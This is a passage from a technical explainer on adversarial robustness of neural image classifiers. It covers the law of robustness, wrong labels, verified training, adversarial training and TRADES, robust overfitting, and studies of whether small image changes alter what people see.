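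3. With p parameters, there are roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which means that L is at least about √(nd/p).

Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary. For MNIST, n is 60,000 and Bubeck and Sellke put d between 15 and 150, so nd is between about 1 million and 10 million. If d is 15, a network with 9,000 parameters would have an L of order 10 or more, while one with 900,000 could have an L of order 1.

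Bubeck and Sellke compare this range with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They call the comparison "highly speculative". The experiments measured robust accuracy on test images under L∞ changes, whereas the theorem concerns training error and an L2 Lipschitz constant. The noise level for MNIST is also a guess. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, but robust networks at the time had at most about a billion.

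*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves a weaker bound, of order √(n/p), which no longer depends on d. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses another bound, of order n^(1/d), which holds for arbitrary distributions of bounded inputs. It grows with n because more points in a limited space have to lie closer together. In 784 dimensions this growth is negligible, since 60,000^(1/784) is only about 1.01.

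The law gives a minimum size for smooth networks, but a network above that size need not be accurate. To show that nd parameters can be enough, Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump on each training input, with the label as its height. In high dimensions the training inputs lie far apart, so the bumps can have modest slopes without overlapping. The resulting function fits every label, including the noisy ones, has a low Lipschitz constant, and is locally safe for a small enough radius. But a typical new input is also far from every training input, so the function outputs 0 there, whatever the correct label.

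### Wrong labels

The law applies only if the network fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early can prevent this. A network that fits every label also fits the wrong ones. Network C could be an example. If someone had recorded the label of the training input 0.25 as 1 instead of 0, the network's spike would fit that wrong label exactly. The spike lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points, but every input between 0.15 and 0.35 is within 0.1 of a misclassified input, so robust accuracy falls by at least 20 points.

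Sanyal and colleagues, and later Paleka and Sanyal, proved that fitting wrong labels creates such vulnerable regions. A small fraction of wrong labels can be enough. Suppose that half of all inputs fall into 50 small regions, each with 1% of the inputs, a single true class and no two points more than ε apart. If 1% of 60,000 training labels are wrong, each region has six wrong labels on average, and the chance that a given region has none is about 0.25%. A network that fits all the labels is therefore vulnerable on nearly half of all inputs, even if it is wrong only at isolated points and its held-out accuracy is close to 100%. The argument requires many inputs to share small regions, which is plausible when each input is a handful of sensor readings but much less so for photographs.

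Requiring local safety makes a wrong label reduce accuracy more. With the wrong pair (0.25, 1) and ε = 0.1, the output at every input between 0.15 and 0.35 has to be within δ of 1. For any δ below 0.5, the network must misclassify that fifth of the interval, so its accuracy is at most 80%. Without the requirement, it could fit the same wrong label and keep 99.9%. Standard robustness avoids this problem because it compares outputs with f(x̂) instead of the label, so the network may ignore the wrong label.

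If the ball around the mislabelled pair overlaps the ball around a correctly labelled one, the requirement is impossible to meet for δ below 0.5, and this conflict can reveal the error in the data. The duplicated SVHN image with two labels is the extreme case, because no function can fit both labels.

More and colleagues show that good behaviour around noisy training examples doesn't carry over to new ones. Their robust loss is the largest squared error within a distance ρ of an example. If the average training error is t, a function with Lipschitz constant L has an average robust training loss of at most (√t + Lρ)², while its loss on new examples is at least σ². The gap between the two robust losses is therefore at least

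σ² − (√t + Lρ)².

For example, if the labels are +1 or −1 and a random tenth of them are wrong, σ² is 0.36. A function that fits all the training labels with Lipschitz constant L = 1 has a robust training loss of at most 0.01 for ρ = 0.1, but a robust loss of at least 0.36 on new examples. A lower L makes the guaranteed gap larger, because it reduces the bound on the training loss while the noise in new labels stays the same.

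### Confidence at a single point

As the CIFAR-10 network with a margin of 10.2 showed, a large margin is little evidence about nearby inputs if L is unknown. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove a general version of this. For any margin, however large, and any loss, however small, some classifier reaches both at a point x₀ while its local Lipschitz constant there exceeds any chosen number. Their example has two scores,

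s₁ = A − k · t and s₂ = 0,

where t is the distance moved from x₀ in one particular direction. The margin at x₀ is A and the slope is k, and a designer can choose them independently. With A = 20 and k = 1,000, the loss at x₀ is about two billionths, but the class changes at a distance of 0.02.

The proof shows that such classifiers exist, but not how often training produces them. A classifier with a steep slope isn't necessarily fragile, because its margin can be large enough to compensate.

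## Experiments that compare robustness with held-out accuracy

A network can in principle be accurate but fragile, or robust but inaccurate. Experiments show which of these kinds of network training produces. Some studies compare networks that all had ordinary training, while others change the training to impose robustness and measure the effect on accuracy.

### Small networks checked with a verifier

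Casadio and colleagues imposed requirements on networks small enough for a verifier to check. They used Fashion-MNIST (60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing) and a reduced set of German traffic signs (12,660 training and 4,170 test images), each with ten classes. On each dataset, they trained a baseline network with the ordinary loss alone and three others with an added penalty for violating one requirement. They used PGD to search for violations within an L∞ distance of 0.1 and gave the penalty a fifth of the weight of the ordinary loss.

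The verifier Marabou then checked 200 test images for each network. The last three columns show the share of images for which the requirement held throughout the ball:

| Images | Requirement in training | Held-out accuracy | Classification robustness | Standard robustness | Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | None (baseline) | 88.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Clothing | Strong classification | 88.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
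| Clothing | Standard | 88.2% | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Clothing | Lipschitz | 86.6% | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | None (baseline) | 92.4% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Strong classification | 91.9% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 93.3% | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Lipschitz | 93.1% | 4.5% | 97.0% | 0% |

The accuracy figures come from networks with 100 hidden units, but the verified networks had only 30, to make verification with Marabou easier. The table therefore doesn't give both accuracy and proven robustness for any single network. If the smaller networks behaved similarly, accuracy barely predicted robustness. On clothing, accuracy varied by only 1.6 percentage points, while standard robustness ranged from 0.5% to 100%.

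The rise in standard robustness probably overstates the improvement, because the requirement depends on the scale of the scores. The scores lay between −100 and 100. Dividing them all by 20 would put them between −5 and 5, so no score could change by more than the allowed 10. Every network would then meet the requirement at every input, with the same predictions and accuracy. Training with a penalty on score changes can reduce that penalty by shrinking the scores.

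Classification robustness, which doesn't depend on scale, rose much less than standard robustness. On traffic signs, Lipschitz training gave 97% standard robustness but only 4.5% classification robustness, or nine images out of 200. The rise in classification robustness from 1.5% to 34% on clothing is more convincing. With 200 images, the 95% interval for the 34% figure is about 27% to 41%.

Marabou did not prove Lipschitz robustness for any image, even on the networks trained for it. With L = 10 and the L∞ norm, the absolute slopes of a score with respect to the 784 pixels of a clothing image can add up to at most 10, an average of at most about 0.013 per pixel. Casadio and colleagues conclude that this requirement is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, so this result may partly reflect the solver's limits.

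They tested three more training methods on the larger networks, using PGD attacks instead of proofs to measure robustness. Adding slightly altered copies of each image to the training data gave the highest accuracy, up to 88.8% on clothing and 94.5% on traffic signs, but these networks resisted attacks less well than the baseline. Selecting a network by accuracy alone would therefore have picked one of the least robust. Training on PGD images gave the lowest accuracy, 85.1% on clothing and 83.5% on traffic signs, and the best resistance to attacks on standard and strong classification robustness. The effect of altered copies depends on network size, however, since in an 18-layer network they improved robustness over the baseline, though by less than the other methods did.

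### Sensitivity across thousands of networks

Eight networks are too few to show how sensitivity and accuracy usually vary together. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak, Bahri and colleagues trained thousands of image classifiers with different sizes, units and training settings, and with up to a billion parameters. Most of their comparisons included only networks that classified every training image correctly, so the *generalization gap* (training accuracy minus held-out accuracy) equaled the held-out error.

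They measured sensitivity with the *Jacobian*, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. They squared the slopes of the softmax outputs, added them, took the square root and averaged the result over test images. For small random noise, the typical change in the output is proportional to this number.

Networks with lower average sensitivity had a smaller generalization gap on all the image datasets tested. Changing only one training setting also moved the two quantities together. Both fell when networks were trained with correct labels instead of random ones, with additional shifted images, with ReLUs instead of a saturating activation, or with small batches instead of the full training set. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the result to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity predicts test loss even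 before training.

Part of this correlation comes from confidence. With two classes, the slope of a softmax probability p is the slope of the score difference times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A network that is unsure about many test images therefore tends to have both steeper outputs and more errors. Novak and colleagues report that slopes of the raw scores, which lack the p(1 − p) factor, predicted held-out performance less well. Some misclassified images also had far lower sensitivity than correctly classified ones, as expected when a network is confident but wrong.

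The measure is also an average over directions and images, so it can miss exceptions that violate local safety. Over the interval from 0 to 1, network C, which has the narrow spike, is on average only three times as steep as network A (3 versus 1), but its Lipschitz constant is 200 times as large (1,000 versus 5). The comparison would have excluded the constant network B, which is insensitive but inaccurate, because it doesn't fit the training labels.

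Novak and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of an MNIST network along paths through its input space. Sensitivity fell sharply near training images and stayed at a steady, higher level along random paths. Ordinary training therefore makes a network less sensitive around its training points, at least on average. But PGD attacks succeed against networks trained this way, so the lower sensitivity does not extend to the worst directions.

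### Accuracy and attack distance on ImageNet

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, measured worst-case changes to images for 18 ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017, all trained in the ordinary way. For each network, they searched for the smallest change that would make it assign an image to a randomly chosen wrong class. They used 1,000 test images and left out those that a network already misclassified. They compared networks by the size of the changes because the best attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

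They fitted this line for the typical L∞ distance:

distance = 0.029 · ln(held-out error) + 0.062.

On the line that Su and colleagues fitted, halving a network's error reduces the distance to an adversarial example by 0.02. The line gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet (56.9% accuracy), or about ten steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, and 0.011 for NASNet (82.7%), or about three steps. Su and colleagues conclude that better accuracy generally reduces robustness.

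This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the fitted line uses only six of the 18 networks. These six lie on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other network in the study beats them on both accuracy and robustness. Among such networks, a more accurate one must be less robust, since otherwise it would beat the other on both measures. Selecting these networks therefore guarantees that the line slopes downward, and the data determine only how steep it is.

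The other networks don't follow the line closely. A small version of MobileNet, with 59.1% accuracy, was among the most vulnerable networks, while AlexNet, with similar accuracy, was the most robust. Within three families of related designs, deeper networks were slightly more robust to L∞ changes and generally more accurate. Su and colleagues found that the family mattered more to robustness than the number of parameters.

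Novak found that, among networks that fit their training data perfectly, the more accurate ones had lower average sensitivity to noise. Su found that smaller attacks could succeed against more accurate networks, but this comparison covered only six selected networks of different designs. The two results are compatible because average sensitivity to noise and the size of the smallest successful attack are different quantities.

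Neither correlation shows what would happen if a developer forced a network to be less sensitive. In Novak's experiments, for example, networks trained on random labels were more sensitive and less accurate, but smoothing such a network would not correct the labels it had learned. To find the effect of a constraint, researchers have to change only the constraint and keep the data and design the same.

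### Adversarial training and its cost

The most common way to impose robustness is *adversarial training*, which replaces training images with altered ones. Mądry and colleagues describe it as solving the following problem:

minimise the average, over all training pairs (x̂, y), of the highest loss(f(x), y) within ε of x̂.

For each batch of images, the procedure has two steps:

1. Run PGD from a random point in the ball around each image to find an input with a high loss.
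2. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on these altered inputs, keeping the original labels.

This problem is close to local safety because it compares the output at every input in the ball with the label y. If the highest loss were small at every training pair, the network would be locally safe for a small δ. In practice, PGD may miss the worst input, and training may not reduce the loss enough.

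On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training had 95.2% held-out accuracy. The same architecture with adversarial training at ε = 8/255 had 87.3% held-out accuracy, which fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered held-out accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

Network size also mattered. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every image the same class, even though networks of the same design classified accurately after ordinary training. Like network B, the small PGD-trained networks were stable but almost useless. Larger networks fitted the altered images better.

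*TRADES*, a method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), lets the developer choose the balance. Its loss for a training pair is

loss(f(x̂), y) + β · (highest loss(f(x), f(x̂)) within ε of x̂).

The first term rewards a correct answer for the original image. The second uses the network's output for that image as the label for every input in the ball, so it corresponds to standard robustness. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and as β grows the best solution approaches a constant network.

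The table shows how β affected networks of one design. The attack was PGD, with ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 99.4% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

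Only β changes within each collection, so this is direct evidence about the effect of the constraint. On CIFAR-10, each point of robustness gained meant a larger loss of accuracy as β grew. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduced accuracy by 4.3 points and increased accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 reduced accuracy by another 5.3 points and increased accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On MNIST the loss of accuracy was negligible, perhaps because the task is easier. The conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore depends on the task, which is consistent with the theorems about separated and overlapping classes.

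Adversarial training also takes more computation. The TRADES paper reports that it is usually more than ten times slower, because every PGD step requires a new gradient calculation. Asante and colleagues reduce the computation by attacking only 20–30% of the images in each batch. They crop, shift or partly erase each image, divide the change in the network's scores by the change in the image, and run PGD on the images with the highest ratios. On four image datasets, this took less time than other methods and gave comparable or higher robust accuracy.

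The ratio can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant of a region that contains both versions of the image. But cropping or erasing usually changes some pixels by much more than 8/255, so the ratio may mostly reflect the network's behavior outside the ball that PGD searches.

### More data and larger networks

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks has since become much smaller on CIFAR-10. The leading network on RobustBench has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under the strongest known attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a weaker attack. On unaltered images, the leading network is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinarily trained network on the same list, compared with a gap of 7.9 points in 2017.

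The comparison with the ordinary network favors adversarial training, because the ordinary network is smaller and was trained without generated images. A large network with ordinary training and the same additional images might exceed 94.78% accuracy. The 1.1-point difference is therefore not an estimate of how much adversarial training alone reduces accuracy.

Much of the progress came from images produced by generative models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews evidence that robust accuracy rises with network size and the amount of training data, and that low-quality generated images limit the benefit. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses up to 50 million generated images for CIFAR-10, a thousand times as many as in the original training set. It also uses the internal representations of a diffusion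 model, a type of image generator, as an additional training signal, which improved both robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images.

Such results are evidence that accuracy and robustness do not trade off at a fixed rate. A stricter robustness constraint can lower accuracy when the data and network stay the same, as TRADES shows, but better data or a larger network can improve both accuracy and robustness.

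But scale alone may not be enough. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from computation, network size, and the amount and quality of data. Using them to choose better settings raised the CIFAR-10 record under AutoAttack by about 3 points. The formulas also predict that matching human performance, at around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes existing training methods, so it is weaker evidence about what other methods could achieve.

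### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can make a network more robust in the balls around its training images while making it less robust in the balls around new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD images for 200 passes through the data and reduced the size of the weight updates tenfold after 100 passes. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after this reduction and fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

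Rice and colleagues call this *robust overfitting*. The table gives their results for L∞ changes of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. "Peak" is the point in training when robust accuracy on test images was highest.

| Images | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end | Held-out accuracy, peak | Held-out accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
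| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the first three rows, held-out accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points. Someone who watched only held-out accuracy would have continued training and made the network less robust. The ImageNet figures are less reliable because Rice and colleagues continued training an existing network and its results fluctuated widely.

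Checking the training images would not have revealed robust overfitting either, because the network does become more resistant to the training attack around those images. Its robustness declines only on images that training didn't use. *Catastrophic overfitting* is a different failure, in which a network learns to resist only a weak attack such as FGSM. A stronger attack on the training images exposes it.

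Because local safety is a requirement on training pairs, it can improve while robustness near test images gets worse. During the second half of the CIFAR-10 run, PGD found steadily fewer violations near training images and steadily more near test images. To a developer tracking local safety with the same attack, the network would have seemed to improve throughout that period. In a more extreme case, Bubeck and Sellke built a function from a smooth bump on each training input, which is locally safe but uninformative away from those inputs.

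The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy on the test images peaks. To estimate that point without using the test images, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and chose the version of a smaller network that was most robust on them. Its robust accuracy on the test images was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best version available. In networks of many widths, stopping at the peak always left the network less robust on the training images than training to the end.

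Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% under the same attack with the older method, just by stopping training at the best point. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell to about 49%. Most of TRADES's apparent advantage therefore came from when training stopped.

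Most other remedies helped less than early stopping, which gave the smaller network 53.1% robust accuracy. Masking out part of each training image gave that network 51.2% at the end of training, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier worked better. It largely prevented the steady decline in robust accuracy, which reached 59.8% at its best point during training but still fluctuated by almost 10 points from one pass through the training data to the next.

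Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised peak robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. The wider network's robust accuracy still fell 7 points from its peak by the end of training.

### Explanations since 2020

Robust overfitting depends on the size of the ball. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared four radii on CIFAR-10 and found much less robust overfitting at 2/255 than at 8/255. This is consistent with the idea that some training images are hard to fit throughout a large ball, and that the network eventually memorises them in a way that doesn't carry over to new images.

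*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists such memorisation as a leading explanation. Another explanation is that training settles on weights where the loss is *sharp*, meaning that a small change in the weights raises it steeply. Averaging the weights from different points in training helps only partly. A third possible cause is wrong labels. More and colleagues also cite work that looks for the altered examples that cause the decline and adjusts training to counteract them.

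*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes the decline to the usual form of adversarial training. PGD looks for the input with the highest loss, which the network may still classify correctly. The proposed method gives the attacker a different goal from the trainer. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the input where that class's score exceeds the right class's score by the most, then picks the input with the largest margin across all wrong classes. The trainer still minimises the ordinary loss on that input. In the paper's experiments, this eliminated robust overfitting, which suggests that long training does not inevitably cause the decline.

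In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that overfitted networks can also be robust on new data. They construct infinitely many classifiers with almost no adversarial training error and good robust accuracy on new inputs. The proof assumes good data, well-separated classes, a suitable radius, and a network large enough for the smoothness of the function it has to learn. They also conclude that some gap between robustness on training data and on new data is inevitable. Like the theorem on separated classes, the proof shows that good networks exist, but not that training will find them.

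## Whether nearby inputs mean the same thing to people

Robustness experiments count any change of class inside the ε-ball as an error. This is fair only if people would give every input in the ball the same label. In the single-input task, for example, the ball of radius 0.1 around 0.45 contains inputs of both classes, so a network that assigns one class to the whole ball must misclassify some of them. No formula gives the correct label for an image, so researchers have to ask people.

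### Changes that a network wrongly ignores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that networks ignore some changes that matter, besides reacting to changes that don't. They could alter what almost any MNIST or ImageNet image showed without changing the network's internal activations. They set no limit on the size of the change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, then looked for such changes inside the ε-ball. An *invariance-based adversarial example* is an altered input x within ε of x̂ for which

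- the network predicts the same class as for x̂, and
- people see a different class.

In an ordinary adversarial example, a small change to the input changes the network's answer but not people's. A constant network, which gives every input the same answer, has no such examples, but it also misses every change that would alter people's answer.

A less extreme case is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changes of up to almost 0.5 rarely affect the rounded image, and the classifier is very robust under L∞. But if someone adds strokes of brightness 0.49 to an image of a 1, people may see a 4, while rounding erases the strokes.

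Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often small changes to an image change the digit people see. For each of 100 random MNIST test images, a program searched for a similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and other distortions. It then changed each pixel's value towards that image's by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

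| Alteration | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The 21% may be somewhat too high, because the count in the text of the 2019 paper is only 14 out of 100 images at this radius.

One network in the study had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images altered by a program at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images the match was 12%, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. The proof behind the 87% correctly shows that the network keeps the original label throughout the ball, but for many of these images that label is no longer right.

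Robust training seems to make networks less likely to agree with people when an altered image shows a different digit. On the images whose digit had changed at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time and a network trained against PGD never did. That comparison is weak, because the 33% represents only seven images and the ordinary network in the 2019 paper also got none right. Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained against PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often about the altered images.

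Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern with 100 hand-made images from the earlier study:

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people on hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD images | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD and invariance-based images | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

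The third network also trained on 500 invariance-based examples with labels from ten people. Its results on both kinds of attack fall between those of the other two networks, so the extra examples shifted the trade-off between resisting one kind and resisting the other but did not remove it.

Held-out accuracy barely reflects the problem because MNIST's test images, like its training images, are centred and cleaned, and contain no faint extra strokes. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the labels in MNIST but don't define a digit. For example, Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4.

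Nor can we tell from the distances between labelled images whether nearby inputs mean the same thing to people. Yang and colleagues found that balls of radius 0.3 around MNIST images of different classes never overlap, so requiring a single label within each ball looks consistent. But their measurements cover only images in the collection, and people saw different digits in other images inside those balls.

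A bound on the sensitivity of a network's scores is less prone to this error, because it allows the predicted class to change within the ball wherever the margin is small. The error comes from requiring the same predicted class everywhere within a fixed radius, or from using a training loss that rewards a large margin at that radius.

### Why no radius is right for every change

Suppose the smallest change that gives an image a new meaning has size ε\*, and some larger change leaves the meaning the same. Then no choice of ε works. If ε is below ε\*, the network's output may still differ after the harmless change, and if ε is above ε\*, the output has to stay the same even after the meaningful one.

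Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. They also proved that constructing a distance that matches meaning is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If images with the same meaning were always closer together than images with different meanings, copying the label of the nearest known image would classify every image correctly.

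*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, about half of them because other papers did. Based on its own tests with people, the paper cautions against using any pixel p-norm to define a small change to an image, and against three alternatives, including distances measured inside a deep network.

### How well people classify attacked images

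If an attack can change what people see in an image, a robust accuracy of 100% is the wrong target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, using attacks on the leading RobustBench network for that dataset. AutoAttack at 8/255 made the network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of these images and then the originals. They were right on about 64% of the altered images. The resulting estimate of average human accuracy, 90.46%, assumes that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly.

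This is a rough figure. Three colleagues are a small and unrepresentative group, and the attack was designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might lower the ceiling further. The three also misclassified more than a tenth of the original images, so around a third of the shortfall from 100% is not due to the attack.

The study counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labelers (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were *invalid*. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction can only raise the network's score, because the team checked only images that the network got wrong. If an alteration turned a cat into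 a dog and the network still labeled it "cat", the benchmark counts that as correct.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture audience that agreed with a fooled classifier about two images altered by at most 8/255. The audience saw a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. This is only an anecdote, since it involved two images and a short list of possible answers, but it fits the larger study.

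Larger changes can make people see a different animal in a photograph, often one chosen in advance. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine animal groups each one belonged to. The changes had an L2 length of at most 30, which is about 20 steps on the 0–255 scale for each of the 150,528 colour values if spread evenly. Random changes of this size don't affect people's answers, and changes designed to fool an ordinary network barely affected them. When the researchers designed the changes with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When they chose the new animal in advance, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

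Random noise had suggested that people were stable at this distance, as it does for many networks, but a directed search showed that they were not. The search used a robust network to find changes that also affected people, so robust networks must share some of the features that people use. People still needed changes about twice as large as the network did for the same effect.

Image changes within the radii of most benchmarks usually affect people only slightly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered copies of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 to 16 steps on the 0–255 scale and unlimited time, people chose the copy that networks scored as more cat-like only a few percentage points more often than chance. This shows that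 people and networks share some sensitivity to the changes, but not that people would relabel the image, because they could choose either copy and still recognise what the photograph showed.

People can also notice a change without changing their answer. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers noticed the change in more than 80% of images altered by 8/255. Some changes that cause networks to make errors barely affect people. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people stayed above 93% accuracy on images covered with geometric masks, while most networks' accuracy often fell sharply even at the easiest level. Human accuracy therefore depends on the kind of change as well as its size.

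### Robust networks and human categories

Robustness around ordinary photographs does not guarantee that a network's class boundaries match people's. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet networks, all trained against changes of 4/255. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the networks confidently choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes. The networks matched an individual's choice 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0 to 86.8%.

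The networks' rates of agreement with people are less bad than they look, because the two networks compared on each picture gave opposite answers to a question with two options. Exactly one of them agreed with the person each time, so the average rate had to be 50%, however good the networks were. The result shows that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others.

A fairer test took 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust training had therefore not closed the gap on these pictures, which are deliberately difficult. The gap on ordinary photographs may be smaller.

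### Counterexamples that an expert would reject

A verifier can also report a counterexample in which the network's answer is reasonable. For example, it may find that the network labels a slightly changed 0 as a 6, when the changed image does resemble a 6. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens. They assume that a domain expert gives each image a set of acceptable labels, and they count a counterexample as a false alarm if the network's label is in that set.

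No expert can look at thousands of images, so they used an ensemble of other classifiers instead. For MNIST, a label was acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers chose it, and for CIFAR-10 if at least four of 13 did. The researchers then checked the ensemble's verdicts by hand for one network from each collection, with ε = 0.03:

| Images | Counterexamples from α,β-CROWN | False alarms, by ensemble | False alarms, by hand |
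|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

(The paper gives 12.86% for the hand-checked MNIST rate, but its own counts come to 11.4%.)

The ensemble is a poor substitute for an expert. On MNIST, it identified only 35 of the 79 false alarms and wrongly dismissed 13 real errors. Its members were trained on the same kind of data as the network under test, and adversarial examples often fool several networks, so the ensemble may make the same mistake as that network. The manual check is also limited, because the researchers did it themselves and report no independent raters.

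Afzal and colleagues also changed the requirement so that the network may give any label the ensemble accepts for the original image. On the same MNIST network, false alarms fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%, and the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307. The new requirement is still a formal property, because it covers every image in the ball once the set of labels is fixed. But if the ensemble accepts both 1 and 7 for the original, the network may label any image in the ball a 7, including one that is plainly a 1.

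### Balls around sentences

"A slightly different input" has a natural meaning for images, but sentences change by whole characters or words, and changing one word can reverse the meaning. For example, a chatbot should not treat "Is it safe to take these painkillers with wine?" and "Is it safe to take these painkillers without wine?" as the same question.

To apply the usual tools, researchers first use a separate program to turn each sentence into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. If the program works well, sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A verifier can then check a ball around an embedding as it would check a ball around an image.

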